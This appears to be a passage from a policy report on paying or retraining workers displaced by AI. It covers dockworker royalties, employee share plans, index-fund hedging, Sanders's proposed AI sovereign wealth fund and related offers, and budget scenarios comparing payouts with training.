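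Full-time registered members earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025). Employers published that figure to show how well they pay, but even a much lower average would be remarkable for a mechanised trade. Much of that pay probably reflects the union's power to close every port on the coast. The Smart Set describes the historian Peter Cole's comparison of San Francisco with Durban, South Africa, where dockworkers had no formal union or political rights. They also faced containerisation but won no such retirement payments.

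### Royalties on the Atlantic coast

On the Atlantic coast a separate union, the International Longshoremen's Association, won a royalty on containerised cargo. In 1958 its members had refused to handle containers packed by other workers away from the pier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972) reports that in November 1960 arbitrators ordered New York employers to pay the royalty, at 35 cents a ton on conventional ships, 70 cents on ships partly fitted for containers and $1 on ships fitted more fully.

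A tonnage royalty grows as containers replace more dock work, whereas the Pacific fund would have been the same size no matter how much cargo the machines moved. The royalty works like a stake indexed to output and does not depend on any one shipping line's profits. Its weakness is that the rate is a fixed number of cents per ton, which inflation erodes. By 2012 employees were receiving $2 a ton, according to USMX (2013), the Atlantic and Gulf employers' alliance. Consumer prices had risen nearly eightfold since 1960, so the royalty remained valuable mainly because tonnage had grown so much.

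Atlantic employers also guaranteed workers' income in exchange for smaller gangs. New York's standard gang fell from 20 men to 17 between 1966 and 1967. The plan guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay to anyone who had worked 700 hours the year before, rising to 2,080 hours' pay in 1969. At the basic rate of $4 an hour, 2,080 hours came to $8,320 a year. A man who found only 1,000 hours of work could then collect $4,320 for the hours he did not work, less any holiday pay, vacation pay and unemployment benefits.

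Other ports guaranteed fewer hours, and newcomers again did worse. In Boston, anyone hired after 1 October 1968 had no right to the guarantee. About 60,000 longshoremen from Maine to Texas struck in 1956, and about 46,000 struck in 1968. New York City had more than 50,000 longshoremen in the 1950s, which is more than the union's total membership in 2024.

The royalty payments continued long after the jobs they compensated for had disappeared. In the 2012 negotiations employers wanted to end or cap the royalty. By their account, the union's demands included stopping new technology, even after half a century of royalties. The next contract held the royalty at its 2011 level of $211 million, plus $14 million for administration, and split anything above that between the union and the carriers, according to Shapiro's *ILA and USMX Come to Six Year Agreement*. Shared equally among today's 45,000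 or so members, $211 million would be about $4,700 each. By the time of that contract, the royalty was going to people who had never loaded a ship by hand. It had become part of the pay for a dock job, so a longshoreman who lost his place in the industry would have lost the royalty too.

### What employee shares do for pay and jobs

Most workers lack the bargaining power that comes from being able to shut a port. For them, the usual way to share in an employer's profits is to own some of its stock. The main American form is the employee stock ownership plan, a retirement plan that holds stock in the employer. Typically, an owner who wants to retire sells to a trust, which borrows the money to buy the shares. The company repays the loan out of its earnings, and as it does so, the trust credits shares to the workers' accounts, usually at no cost to them.

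In a 1998 study, Peter Kardas, Adria Scharf and Jim Keogh compared 102 employee-owned companies in Washington State with 499 others of similar size and industry. Workers at the employee-owned companies earned 5 to 12 percent more and had about $32,000 each in retirement benefits, versus about $12,700 at the other companies. The comparison probably overstates the benefits of employee ownership. An owner can sell to employees this way only if the company earns enough to repay the loan, so struggling firms rarely do. Well-run firms may also be more willing to share ownership.

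Comparing the same firms before and after they adopt a plan partly solves this problem. E. Han Kim and Paige Ouimet did this for listed US companies in a 2014 study. They found that plans holding less than 5 percent of the shares raised both productivity and pay at firms with a moderate number of employees. Larger plans had small effects on average, because managers often used them to save cash by replacing wages with shares, or to fend off a takeover.

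The effects were also weaker at firms with many employees, perhaps because each worker receives a smaller share of the profit from their own extra effort. In a company of 1,000 people who own all the shares equally, a worker whose extra effort adds $1,000 to profits receives $1 of it. Any gain in productivity must therefore come from colleagues encouraging each other or from managers sharing information, both of which are easier in a small firm.

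Freeman is right that firms with a worker stake perform better on average, but the difference is slight. In 2016, Ernest O'Boyle, Pankaj Patel and Erik Gonzalez-Mulé combined 102 samples covering about 57,000 firms and found a correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and performance. A correlation of that size would mean that ownership explains less than 0.2 percent of the variation in performance between firms.

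In the 2010 US General Social Survey, 2.6 percent of private-sector employees who owned stock in their employer said they had lost a job to a layoff in the past year, against 12.1 percent of all private-sector workers. But people who are laid off often lose their stock too, and would then be counted as non-owners. Fidan Kurtulus and Douglas Kruse avoided this problem by following listed firms from 1999 to 2011, and found that those with employee ownership cut fewer jobs when unemployment rose. This finding is about recessions, when a firm may keep workers because it expects to need them again. A firm has no such reason if software has taken over the work, and in the model of competing firms, even large profit shares barely slowed automation.

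Recent schemes responding to AI mostly reward workers who stay. An article in Time arguing for wider employee ownership reports that Samsung averted a strike in South Korea by promising employees 10.5 percent of the operating profits of its AI chip business. A worker whom Samsung had already laid off would presumably get nothing. The same article mentions a fund at the US telephone company Verizon for employees displaced by AI, which is closer to what a laid-off worker would need. IPPR's *Capital Gains* recommends expanding Britain's employee ownership trusts, which give staff collective control of a company. Individual staff own no shares, though, so they take nothing with them when they leave.

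### One employer or the whole market

Suppose the clerk has $100,000 of retirement savings and software is about to transform her industry. There is a 75 percent chance that her employer adopts it successfully and lays her off, and its share price rises 40 percent. There is a 25 percent chance that a rival adopts it first, and her employer goes bankrupt and lays her off too. Either way her pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000. A fund that holds the employer, the rival and hundreds of other companies rises 5 percent in both cases. The table shows what her savings are worth afterwards.

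| What happens | All in her employer's shares | A tenth in her employer's shares | All in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer prospers and she keeps her shares | $140,000 | $108,500 | $105,000 |
| Employer prospers, but she had to sell at the old price | $100,000 | $104,500 | $105,000 |
| Rival ruins the employer | $0 | $94,500 | $105,000 |

If she can keep the shares, they are worth $105,000 on average, the same as the fund. But they are worthless if her employer fails, which is also when she can expect no severance pay and many former colleagues may be applying for the same jobs. If she has to sell when she leaves, the average falls to $75,000, because she still bears the whole loss if the firm fails and gets none of the gain if it succeeds.

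The rules for workers who leave matter as much as the number of shares they hold. In a US employee stock ownership plan, a worker who is laid off before retirement age may have to wait until the sixth year after she leaves for payments to begin, and the company can then spread them over five years. Some plans convert her shares to cash soon after she leaves, so she misses any later rise in their value. Others keep her account invested in the shares, so her payout still depends on how well her former employer does. Workers usually lose some or all of their shares if they leave within the first few years.

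The US energy company Enron is the standard warning about workers holding their employer's stock. At the end of 2000, about 62 percent of the assets in its main retirement plan were in Enron stock, which was worth more than $80 a share. Within a year the price had fallen below $1, and Enron filed for bankruptcy and laid off about 4,000 people. A 2006 federal law lets workers at listed companies sell employer stock at any time if they bought it with their own contributions, and after three years' service if the employer contributed it. Many employee stock ownership plans are exempt and only have to let workers start to diversify once they are 55 and have been in the plan for ten years.

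If the employer adds $10,000 of stock to the clerk's existing pay and savings, at worst she ends up where she started. But workers take a risk when shares replace wages or a diversified pension. In 1994, many United Airlines employees accepted lower pay in return for 55 percent of the company, and the airline filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

### Retirement savings and the worker's own displacement

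Hera Hyeonseo Lee argues in ProMarket (May 2026) that workers whose retirement savings are in diversified funds are "financially invested in the acceleration of their own displacement" if share prices partly reflect expected savings on labour. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500, nearly all closely involved in AI, made up about 19 percent of the index in 2015 and almost 41 percent in 2025. Many employers now enrol workers in a retirement plan automatically, and most of the money goes into a default fund that the workers never chose.

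Lee's larger concern is that politicians would hesitate to break up an AI company or make firms pay for the workers they replace. Either step would immediately lower share prices and the value of millions of retirement accounts, while the benefits would come more slowly and be harder to see.

Lee somewhat overstates the exposure by saying that forty cents of every dollar saved goes to these ten companies. That is true of an S&P 500 fund, but the usual default fund also holds bonds and foreign shares. If 60 percent of it were in large US companies, about 24 cents would go to the ten. The clerk's saving also does little to pay for the software that replaces her, because her fund mostly buys existing shares from other investors. If she sold her holdings, her employer would automate just as fast.

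For the clerk as an individual, the link between automation and her savings is a reason to hold the fund. Her main risk is that AI will be better at her job than anyone expected, in which case AI companies and the firms that use their products will probably be worth more. The fund can therefore serve as a hedge, an asset that gains value when something else goes wrong. If AI disappoints, the fund may fall, but she is more likely to keep her salary. Freeman's worker who owned the robot that replaced her had a perfect hedge, and an index fund is a much weaker one.

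How much weaker it is depends on how much she has saved. A loss of $15,000 a year for 20 years, discounted at 4 percent, is worth about $204,000 today. If the AI boom that eliminates her job also raises her $100,000 fund by an extra 20 percent, she gains $20,000, about a tenth of what she loses. To cover the whole loss, she would need about $1 million in the fund, which few clerks have.

The hedge has other weaknesses. Share prices already reflect the automation that investors expect, so the fund compensates her only if AI goes further than that. She would usually pay a tax penalty to withdraw the money in middle age. If the gains from AI go mainly to private companies or to customers, she could lose her job without her fund rising. In a financial crash that caused a recession, she could lose her savings and salary at once.

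Lee suggests larger Social Security pensions, or index funds that hold every company in equal amounts. Equal holdings would cut the ten largest companies to 2 percent of a 500-company fund. That would reduce the damage if AI shares collapsed and might make regulation easier to pass. But it would remove much of the hedge against AI doing well. A larger public pension would not depend on how AI does, though it would do little for a 40-year-old clerk until she retired.

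## Current proposals for public ownership of AI companies

An index fund leaves out companies that are not publicly traded, and the clerk has too little saved for gains on the others to make up her loss. Since late 2025, two AI companies, a US senator and President Trump have suggested ways to give the public a direct claim on AI companies. None of these plans has taken effect.

### Half of every large AI company

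The most detailed plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a bill that Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It went to the Finance Committee the same day, and in August the tracking service BillTrack50 listed no later action and no other sponsor. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters would have to introduce it again.

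Companies would pay Sanders's tax in shares. Each would issue new ones to the Treasury until the government held 50 percent of every class. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a firm with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100. To give the state a fraction *s* of a company that has *S* shares, the company must issue

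$$n=\frac{s}{1-s}\,S$$

new ones. A 5 percent stake takes only about 5.3 new shares for every 100. The company loses no cash, but at 50 percent an investor who owned a tenth of it now owns a twentieth. Meidner's plan for Sweden would have diluted shareholders in the same way, but gradually. Sanders's tax would start 90 days after the bill became law.

Sanders calls the tax one-time, but whenever a company later issued shares to investors or as staff pay, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

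The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI business, whether or not it is publicly traded. The bill defines AI business as work related to AI data centres, the computing equipment inside them, large AI models or advanced robots. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Chip makers and some makers of network equipment would count as AI companies, and so might a firm that only resells another company's model. The clerk's employer would not count, because it only uses the software. *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), published by the libertarian magazine Reason, calls the reliance on gross receipts savvy. A test based on profits would miss AI firms that have large sales but lose money.

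Companies such as Google and Microsoft would have 90 days to split their AI business from their other businesses, so that the public would own half of only the AI business. After the split, the AI company could not own part of a non-AI business, belong to one, share directors with one or form a joint venture with one. Read literally, these rules would also force Microsoft to give up its large shareholding in OpenAI.

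Seven commissioners would vote the shares and choose as many company directors as the votes allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. When one party controls both chambers, its leaders would write all the lists, although *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, describes them as bipartisan. The main safeguard is a rule that no more than four commissioners may belong to the same party.

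The directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the company's expense, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block a decision but could not pass one alone. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders presents this power to block as one of the bill's two aims, alongside sharing the money. The commission would not have this power over the firm that laid off the clerk.

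Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that paying out 5 percent of it, or $350 billion, each year would give every American more than $1,000. Congress would have to approve the payout each year, as Alaska's legislature does, and could spend the money on health care or housing instead. It is also doubtful that the fund would have enough cash. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expects the cash to come from company dividends and acknowledges that many AI firms make no profit. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for it to receive $350 billion.

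### Offers from AI companies and the White House

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a 13-page paper in April 2026, before Sanders announced his bill. The company introduced the paper in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. The paper also proposes robot taxes and safety nets that start automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the paper a starting point, and by June the company had received more than 400 responses to it.

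Altman had also been privately pitching a government stake to Trump's officials, according to Fortune (2026). Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reported that OpenAI would donate the shares and that the returns might fund a household dividend. By July, the possible stake was 5 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), which described the talks as very preliminary. No deal appears to have followed.

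Altman wants other leading AI companies to do the same. When the figure came out, Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, according to Tom's Hardware. Even if every company in Sanders's bill joined, a 5 percent stake at his office's valuations would be worth about $700 billion and pay roughly $100 a person each year. Sebastian Mallaby, a host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, raised the possibility that Altman is making the offer to win government or public support.

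Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", but he has published no plan to do so. He signed an order in February 2025 calling for a national sovereign wealth fund, but by June 2026 the country still had none, according to the news service The Center Square. His administration has instead taken stakes one company at a time. American Action Forum counts more than a dozen, starting with a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a condition of its takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel.

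Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed sovereign wealth funds among policy ideas for study in October 2025. Sanders cites this as support in his bill, which overstates Anthropic's position. Anthropic thought grants for workforce training would be useful at any speed of disruption, and reserved national funds with stakes in AI for the fastest scenario. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similarly conditional case in June 2026, quoted in Roll Call. He wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour on a large scale, many people would probably need long-term income support. He suggested paying for it through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and named universal capital accounts as another option.

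### California's reviews

California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 21 May, commits the state to studying these questions but does not fund any payments. Newsom gave the state's labour agency 180 days to review support for displaced workers, including severance in "stock or other forms of equity". He told other officials to look for rules that hinder employee-owned companies. A third group had until 15 October to propose ways to direct part of AI companies' revenue to useful AI projects that the market would not pay for.

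*Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (California governor's office, 2026) lists "universal basic capital concepts" among the policies under study, though the term does not appear in the order. The last of the order's 180-day deadlines passed on 17 November. The agencies report to the governor, who does not have to act on their recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The clearest result so far is a public dashboard of AI-related job losses, which the state launched in June with the University of California's California Policy Lab (Meberg, *California becomes the first state to launch a tool monitoring AI*, 2026).

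### Five design choices

Trump Accounts, the children's accounts that opened in July, are the only federal scheme of this kind already running. They are a useful comparison because they avoid most of the difficult choices.

| Choice | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's reported offer | Trump Accounts | Severance in shares, under review in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people or the state get shares | Companies must issue them | Companies donate them | Government, families and others pay for them | Employers give them to laid-off workers |
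| Which companies | Those with over $200 million a year from AI business | OpenAI, and any others that agree | Mainly US companies in an index | Any employer, whether or not it makes AI |
| Private companies | Yes | Only volunteers | No | Possibly |
| Who votes | Seven commissioners | Undecided | Fund managers | Undecided |
| Can people sell? | No | Undecided | From age 18 | Undecided |

By buying an index fund, the government would avoid having to define an AI company, but it would get no stake in privately held firms. A law that defines AI companies could cover those firms too, though Congress might have to keep rewriting the definition as other kinds of business began to profit from AI.

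The choice of companies also affects how well the stake protects the clerk. A fund of AI companies would be a better hedge than an index fund, because it would probably gain more if AI did her job better than expected. It would also fall further if AI did worse than expected. She might still have her salary then, but a government relying on the fund to pay for housing or health care would need another source of money.

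### Why take shares when the state can tax profits?

A corporation tax already gives the state a share of profits. The US federal rate is 21 percent and applies to profitable corporations in every industry, so nobody has to decide which ones are AI companies. Supporters of public ownership argue that public shareholdings are harder than taxes for companies to avoid and for later governments to undo, and that people see income from shares as something they have earned.

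Sanders's fund and a higher corporation tax could bring the state similar amounts of money. If an AI company earned a taxable profit of $10 billion, it would pay $2.1 billion in tax, and the fund would have a claim on half of the remaining $7.9 billion, or $3.95 billion. The state's total would be $6.05 billion, the same amount a corporation tax of 60.5 percent would raise. The company would owe the tax every year, but the fund would receive cash only when the company paid a dividend.

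Public ownership would be harder to reverse than a tax. Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent with a single law in 2017. To undo Sanders's fund, a later Congress would have to sell the shares or hand trillions of dollars back to their former owners, which would be hard to do quietly. The payout would be no safer than a tax, though, because Congress could cut it in any year, as Alaska's legislature has done with the state's own dividend. Accounts in people's own names would be harder to take back, but Sanders's bill would not create any.

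A levy paid in shares is harder to avoid than a tax on profits. Companies can cut their tax bills by booking profits in low-tax countries. US law also lets them deduct the cost of most equipment and domestic research immediately, so a company that is investing heavily may owe nothing for years. A shareholder has a claim on the profits wherever the company books them and whenever they arrive. The levy is also easier to administer than a wealth tax, because the government doesn't need to know what a company is worth to collect half of its shares. But a company that loses money now will start to pay corporation tax if it later becomes profitable enough to use up its past losses.

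Sanders's tax would also give companies a reason to stay small. The owners of a company with $199 million in AI sales would keep the whole company, but at $201 million they would lose half of it. The company would then have to double in value for them to be as well off as before. To limit avoidance, the tax would treat companies under common control as one, and a firm that moved its legal home abroad would generally remain liable if Americans still owned or ran it. The rules probably would not cover a company that starts abroad, and The Center Square quotes critics who expect AI firms to leave.

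The argument that people have earned the income rests on how companies built their models. Sanders says that AI firms trained them on books, songs, code and conversations that the public created, so the public would be collecting a return on its own work. Newsom has contrasted ownership with universal basic income. "We don't need charity. We need ownership," he said, in remarks reproduced by NCEO, a group that promotes employee ownership. If voters agree, they may defend a dividend more fiercely than a welfare payment, which surveys can test.

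The argument is a weak justification for this bill, though. Much of the training material came from people outside the United States, who would receive nothing. The tax would also take half of chip makers and robot makers, which depend much less on books and songs. And a government could just as well call the corporation tax the public's return on the schools, courts and research that every company uses.

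The corporation tax also reaches gains that an AI fund would miss. Suppose the clerk's employer replaces her $60,000 salary with software that costs $30,000, and the AI company makes a $6,000 profit on the sale. The employer's profit rises by $30,000, and the corporation tax takes $6,300 of that, plus $1,260 from the AI company. The fund would have a claim on only $2,370. If the AI company had little competition and could charge $58,000 for the same software, the fund's claim would rise to $13,430, and the tax on the employer's gain would fall to $420. Public ownership of AI companies therefore makes more sense than a general tax on profits when those companies, rather than the firms that use AI, keep most of the gains.

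Unlike a tax, a share can also carry a vote. Sanders told reporters that he wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments, which goes further than Altman's plan. If Congress wanted only revenue, it could take non-voting shares or raise the corporation tax.

### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owned part of an AI company would also decide whether the company's models were safe to release. Axios points out that even a 5 percent stake would give Washington a financial interest in that decision. It might approve a risky model because the shares would rise, or delay a model from a rival that had refused to give up shares. Taking the same percentage from every company, as Sanders proposes, would remove the reason to favour one over another. A corporation tax also gives the Treasury an interest in company profits, but no seat on the board.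 Norway largely avoids this conflict of interest by buying small stakes in foreign companies, which it does not regulate.

American Action Forum also worries about competition. US law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, yet the commission would place directors with the same five goals on the boards of all the AI companies. Sanders's bill forbids the commission from coordinating rivals, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this. The fund would gain no value when one of its companies won customers from another, so its directors would have little financial reason to press for lower prices. Higher software prices would slow automation, much as a tax on each automated job would, and customers would bear the cost.

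Investment could also fall, because the fund would take half of all new shares and put in no money. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, sells shares to raise $10 billion for a data centre. If the data centre adds exactly $10 billion to the company's value, the fund's stake grows from $50 billion to $55 billion, the new investors hold $10 billion, and the earlier private shareholders' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. The earlier shareholders would gain only if the data centre added more than $20 billion, so they would reject many worthwhile projects.

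Borrowing or reinvesting profits would avoid this problem, since the fund would bear half the cost. Established companies could do that, but young ones that lose money depend on selling shares. A corporation tax with immediate deductions burdens a profitable company less, because the state gives up 21 cents of tax for each dollar the company invests and later takes 21 cents of each dollar it earns.

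Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. That is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But programmes that relied on the payout would lose their funding, and Congress would be reluctant to let a large AI company fail if its dividends paid for people's health care. The bill bars the fund from using its own money to rescue companies, though Congress could use other money.

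Savers would also lose money at the start. If the clerk had $24,000 of her retirement savings in large companies whose whole value came from AI, the new shares would cost her about $12,000, equal to 12 annual payments of $1,000. The richest tenth of Americans, who own most shares, would bear most of the cost.

### Targeted help and combined schemes

Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, argues for spending AI revenue on jobs and targeted help. Targeted help costs less than paying everyone while few people are losing their jobs. From 2023 to 2025, about 1.1 million Americans a year lost jobs they had held for at least three years, whatever the cause. Paying each of them about $204,000, the present value of the clerk's loss, would cost about $224 billion a year, well below the $350 billion that Sanders's fund would need to pay everyone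 about $1,000.

Full compensation would weaken people's reasons to look for work, however, and officials would still have to decide who counted as displaced.

Paying for jobs creates openings, which training alone cannot do. In the model by Jaimovich and colleagues, newly trained service workers pushed down the pay of existing ones. If the government spent AI revenue on hiring more carers, demand for carers would rise along with the supply of trained people. But such jobs can be as vulnerable to politics as a dividend, and Congress ended its own public jobs programme in 1982.

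Share ownership and retraining can also be combined, as Huang and Manning suggest for truck drivers. California's order also required the agency that reviewed severance paid in equity to recommend ways of connecting unemployed people with training, including through Workforce Pell Grants, which pay for short job courses.

One way to combine retraining and shared ownership would be to give each displaced worker a training credit that she could convert into shares. Suppose a clerk received $20,000. At 30, she would probably do best to spend it on a technical course, since a 13 percent rise on a $45,000 salary would bring in $5,850 a year for decades. At 60, she might prefer a share fund that paid her about $4,500 a year until she was 65, assuming a 4 percent return, without having to persuade an employer to hire her for new work. People might choose badly, so an hour with a job-centre counsellor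 would be a cheap addition.

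## Budget scenarios and a worked comparison of payouts

Whether a country should offer displaced workers training or shares depends partly on how many workers are displaced and who receives the extra income from AI. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes four ways the US economy might develop over 30 years and estimates how each would affect the federal budget. It assigns no probabilities to these scenarios. They start from Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecasts and add faster growth in total factor productivity, the output that firms get from a given amount of labour and capital.

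| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 16% higher | 39 points of GDP lower |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The highest-income fifth | 16% higher | 49 points lower |
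| 3. Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% | The highest-income fifth | 16% higher | 49 points lower |
| 4. Capital gains and jobs do not return | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the highest-income fifth | 35% higher | 49 points lower |

### What growth does to the debt

The CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. The first scenario would lower the 2056 figure to 136 percent and the other three would lower it to 126 percent, so debt would still grow faster than the economy in all four.

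Most of the improvement comes from spending growing more slowly than GDP. Existing retirees' pensions rise with prices rather than wages, and the projections assume that much of the rest of the budget grows only with inflation for ten years. Slower spending growth accounts for 30 of the 39 points in the first scenario, and higher tax revenue for only 2. Dynan and colleagues call the improvement partly illusory, because Congress has kept most of this spending roughly level as a share of GDP for decades. If it did so again, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain. A government that hoped to pay for retraining or a share fund out of the savings from growth might find those savings small.

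Debt falls further in the second scenario because the highest-income fifth pays an average of 25.9 percent of its income in federal tax, against 20.6 percent for all households. The fourth scenario has twice the extra growth but reduces debt by no more than the second, because all the extra income goes to capital, which the government taxes lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate that new investments earning just enough to be worth making are taxed at about 10 percent. They put the rate on older assets and unusually high profits at about 28 percent, since the company pays 21 percent and the shareholder pays about 9 percent of what is left. They average the two rates to get 19 percent, then lower that to 15 percent to allow for evasion.

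If the highest-income fifth received the same gains partly as wages and partly as capital income, debt would be about 81 percent of GDP, 94 points lower instead of 49. That 45-point difference is perhaps the paper's best budget argument for either taxing capital more heavily or owning some of it.

### Why ownership enters only in the fourth scenario

In the third scenario, about 3 million people in a labour force of 170 million are out of work because of AI at any one time. By comparison, Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. New jobs appear, but the people laid off lack the skills for them. Training and wage insurance can therefore lead to jobs, and Dynan and colleagues add both in this scenario, along with more generous unemployment insurance. They favour courses short enough that people can retrain again later.

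In the fourth scenario, 6 percent of workers, or about 10 million people, lose jobs that do not come back. Those who keep their jobs gain nothing from the growth except somewhat better public services. Dynan and colleagues still include training but add policies that do not rely on employers having vacancies: public jobs, earlier retirement, a basic income, higher taxes on capital and public ownership of businesses. Public ownership appears only in this scenario because in no other does income move from labour to capital on a large scale. In the third, labour keeps its usual share, so ordinary taxes can still reach most of the gains.

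The sorting is a judgment, because Dynan and colleagues do not estimate what training, wage insurance or public ownership would cost or achieve. It also depends on the third scenario's assumption that people who still have jobs make up for all the work that displaced people no longer do. If they did not, GDP would be lower and the debt would fall by less, at a time when the government had more people to support.

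### The starting case

Putting the two remedies side by side in dollars takes some assumptions. Suppose the government owns a fund worth $7 trillion, which is what the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimated for his proposed stake in AI companies at June 2026 prices. The fund pays out 4 percent of its value in cash each year, and its shares keep pace with inflation but do no better. There are 340 million people, of whom 10 million have lost work to AI, and each of those 10 million loses $15,000 a year, as the clerk does. With a fund *F*, a payout rate *r*, a population *P* and a number of displaced workers *D*, the yearly payments are

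$$\text{payment to everyone}=\frac{rF}{P},\qquad \text{payment to displaced workers only}=\frac{rF}{D}$$

Shared among everyone, the fund comes to about $20,600 a person and pays about $820 a year, which replaces 5 percent of the clerk's loss. Replacing all of it would take $375,000 of capital, 18 times her share. Providing that much capital for every American would take about $128 trillion, or roughly four times what the country produces in a year. Taxes could not easily fund the payments instead. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

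If the same fund paid only displaced workers, its $280 billion a year would give each of them $28,000, or 34 times the universal payment. With her new salary of $45,000, the clerk would have $73,000, more than she earned before she was laid off, so the government would have to cap the payment. Capped at $15,000, the payments would cost $150 billion and leave enough to give every American about $380. The fund could cover losses of $15,000 for up to 18.7 million people, or 11 percent of the labour force.

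Many people in the fourth scenario would lose more than the clerk's $15,000, because the clerk found another job and the 10 million have no work at all. A $28,000 payment would replace less than half the income of someone who earned $60,000 and now earns nothing. US unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a person's old wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. The entire $7 trillion fund would do little more than extend payments at that rate to the whole year.

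To decide who qualifies, Dynan and colleagues suggest looking for mass layoffs, shrinking occupations or large falls in pay when people find new work. If looser rules doubled the number of recipients to 20 million, each could receive only $14,000. They also point out that wage insurance treats people in the same job differently. The clerk, now earning $45,000, would receive a top-up, while a colleague who had always earned $45,000 would get nothing.

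### What training buys for the money

Jacobs estimates that about $500 million a year pays for some 200,000 training vouchers, or about $2,500 each. The $7 trillion fund would pay out 560 times that $500 million each year. At the present rate, giving a voucher to each of 10 million people would take 50 years. Dynan and colleagues report that public spending on training and job services, relative to GDP, is less than a fifth of the average for advanced economies.

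The table lists the fund alongside the programmes whose effects researchers have measured, either in randomised trials or by comparing similar workers. The last column compares each yearly gain with the clerk's $15,000 loss.

| Help | Cost per person | Yearly gain | Share of her loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the fund for everyone | $20,600 of capital | $820, indefinitely | 5% |
| Share of the fund for 10 million displaced workers | $700,000 of capital | $28,000, indefinitely | 187% |
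| Job-centre voucher | About $2,500 | None detected in a randomised trial, about $5,900 in a matched comparison | 0 to 39% |
| Sectoral programme (WorkAdvance) | $4,459 to $7,527 | $1,965 | 13% |
| Training for workers who lost jobs to imports | Up to $50,000 | $5,000, averaged over ten years | 33% |
| Wage insurance for workers around 50 | Up to $10,000 | $4,500 in earnings, averaged over four years | 30% |

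The programmes served different people in different years, so the rows are only a rough guide to what the clerk would gain. The large figure for vouchers comes from a study that followed trainees for only nine months.

A sectoral programme is still good value. Suppose a place costs $6,000. If the government put that sum into the fund in the clerk's name, it would pay her $240 a year. If she took the course instead and earned the average gain of $1,965 a year, her extra earnings would match the government's outlay after about three years. At a 4 percent discount rate, ten years of that gain would be worth about $15,900. After ten years, though, the fund would still hold her $6,000.

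In the third scenario, combining the two can save money. Compensating 3.4 million people at $15,000 each would cost $51 billion a year. Training all of them at $6,000 each would cost about $20 billion once, which is 40 times what the country now spends on vouchers. If they gained an average of $1,965 a year from the training, the yearly compensation bill would fall by $6.7 billion, and the training would pay for itself in about three years.

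### When many people retrain at once

That calculation assumes that the last trainee gains as much as the first, which is unlikely. In the model by Jaimovich and colleagues, newly trained service workers lowered the pay of existing ones. Jacobs thinks there may not be enough skilled jobs to retrain into, because earlier technologies reduced the number of such jobs for years even when they did not raise unemployment.

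If half of each trainee's gain comes at the expense of other workers, the country gains about $980 a year for each $6,000 course and needs about six years to recover the cost. WorkAdvance's effect on earnings had lasted that long when last measured, so the training would only just break even. If the skills went out of date after five years, as skills for AI-exposed jobs easily might, the country would lose money.

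Training does worse in the fourth scenario, where the economy has 10 million fewer jobs. A course can help the clerk get a job that somebody else would have had, but the total number of people without work barely changes. The fund does not have this problem, and its payments can also raise demand for other people's work, as the dividend may have done in Alaska.

### When share prices rise or fall

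Each row of the next table changes one assumption of the starting case, except the row for the 20-year wait, which also raises the annual return on the shares from 4 to 5 percent after inflation.

| Change | Value of the fund | Yearly payment to everyone | Yearly payment to displaced workers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7 trillion | $820 | $28,000 |
| Payout of 5 percent | $7 trillion | $1,030 | $35,000 |
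| Share prices double | $14 trillion | $1,650 | $56,000 |
| Share prices halve | $3.5 trillion | $410 | $14,000 |
| Share prices fall 78 percent | $1.5 trillion | $180 | $6,200 |
| No payout for 20 years (5 percent return), then a 4 percent payout | $18.6 trillion | $2,190 | $74,300 |
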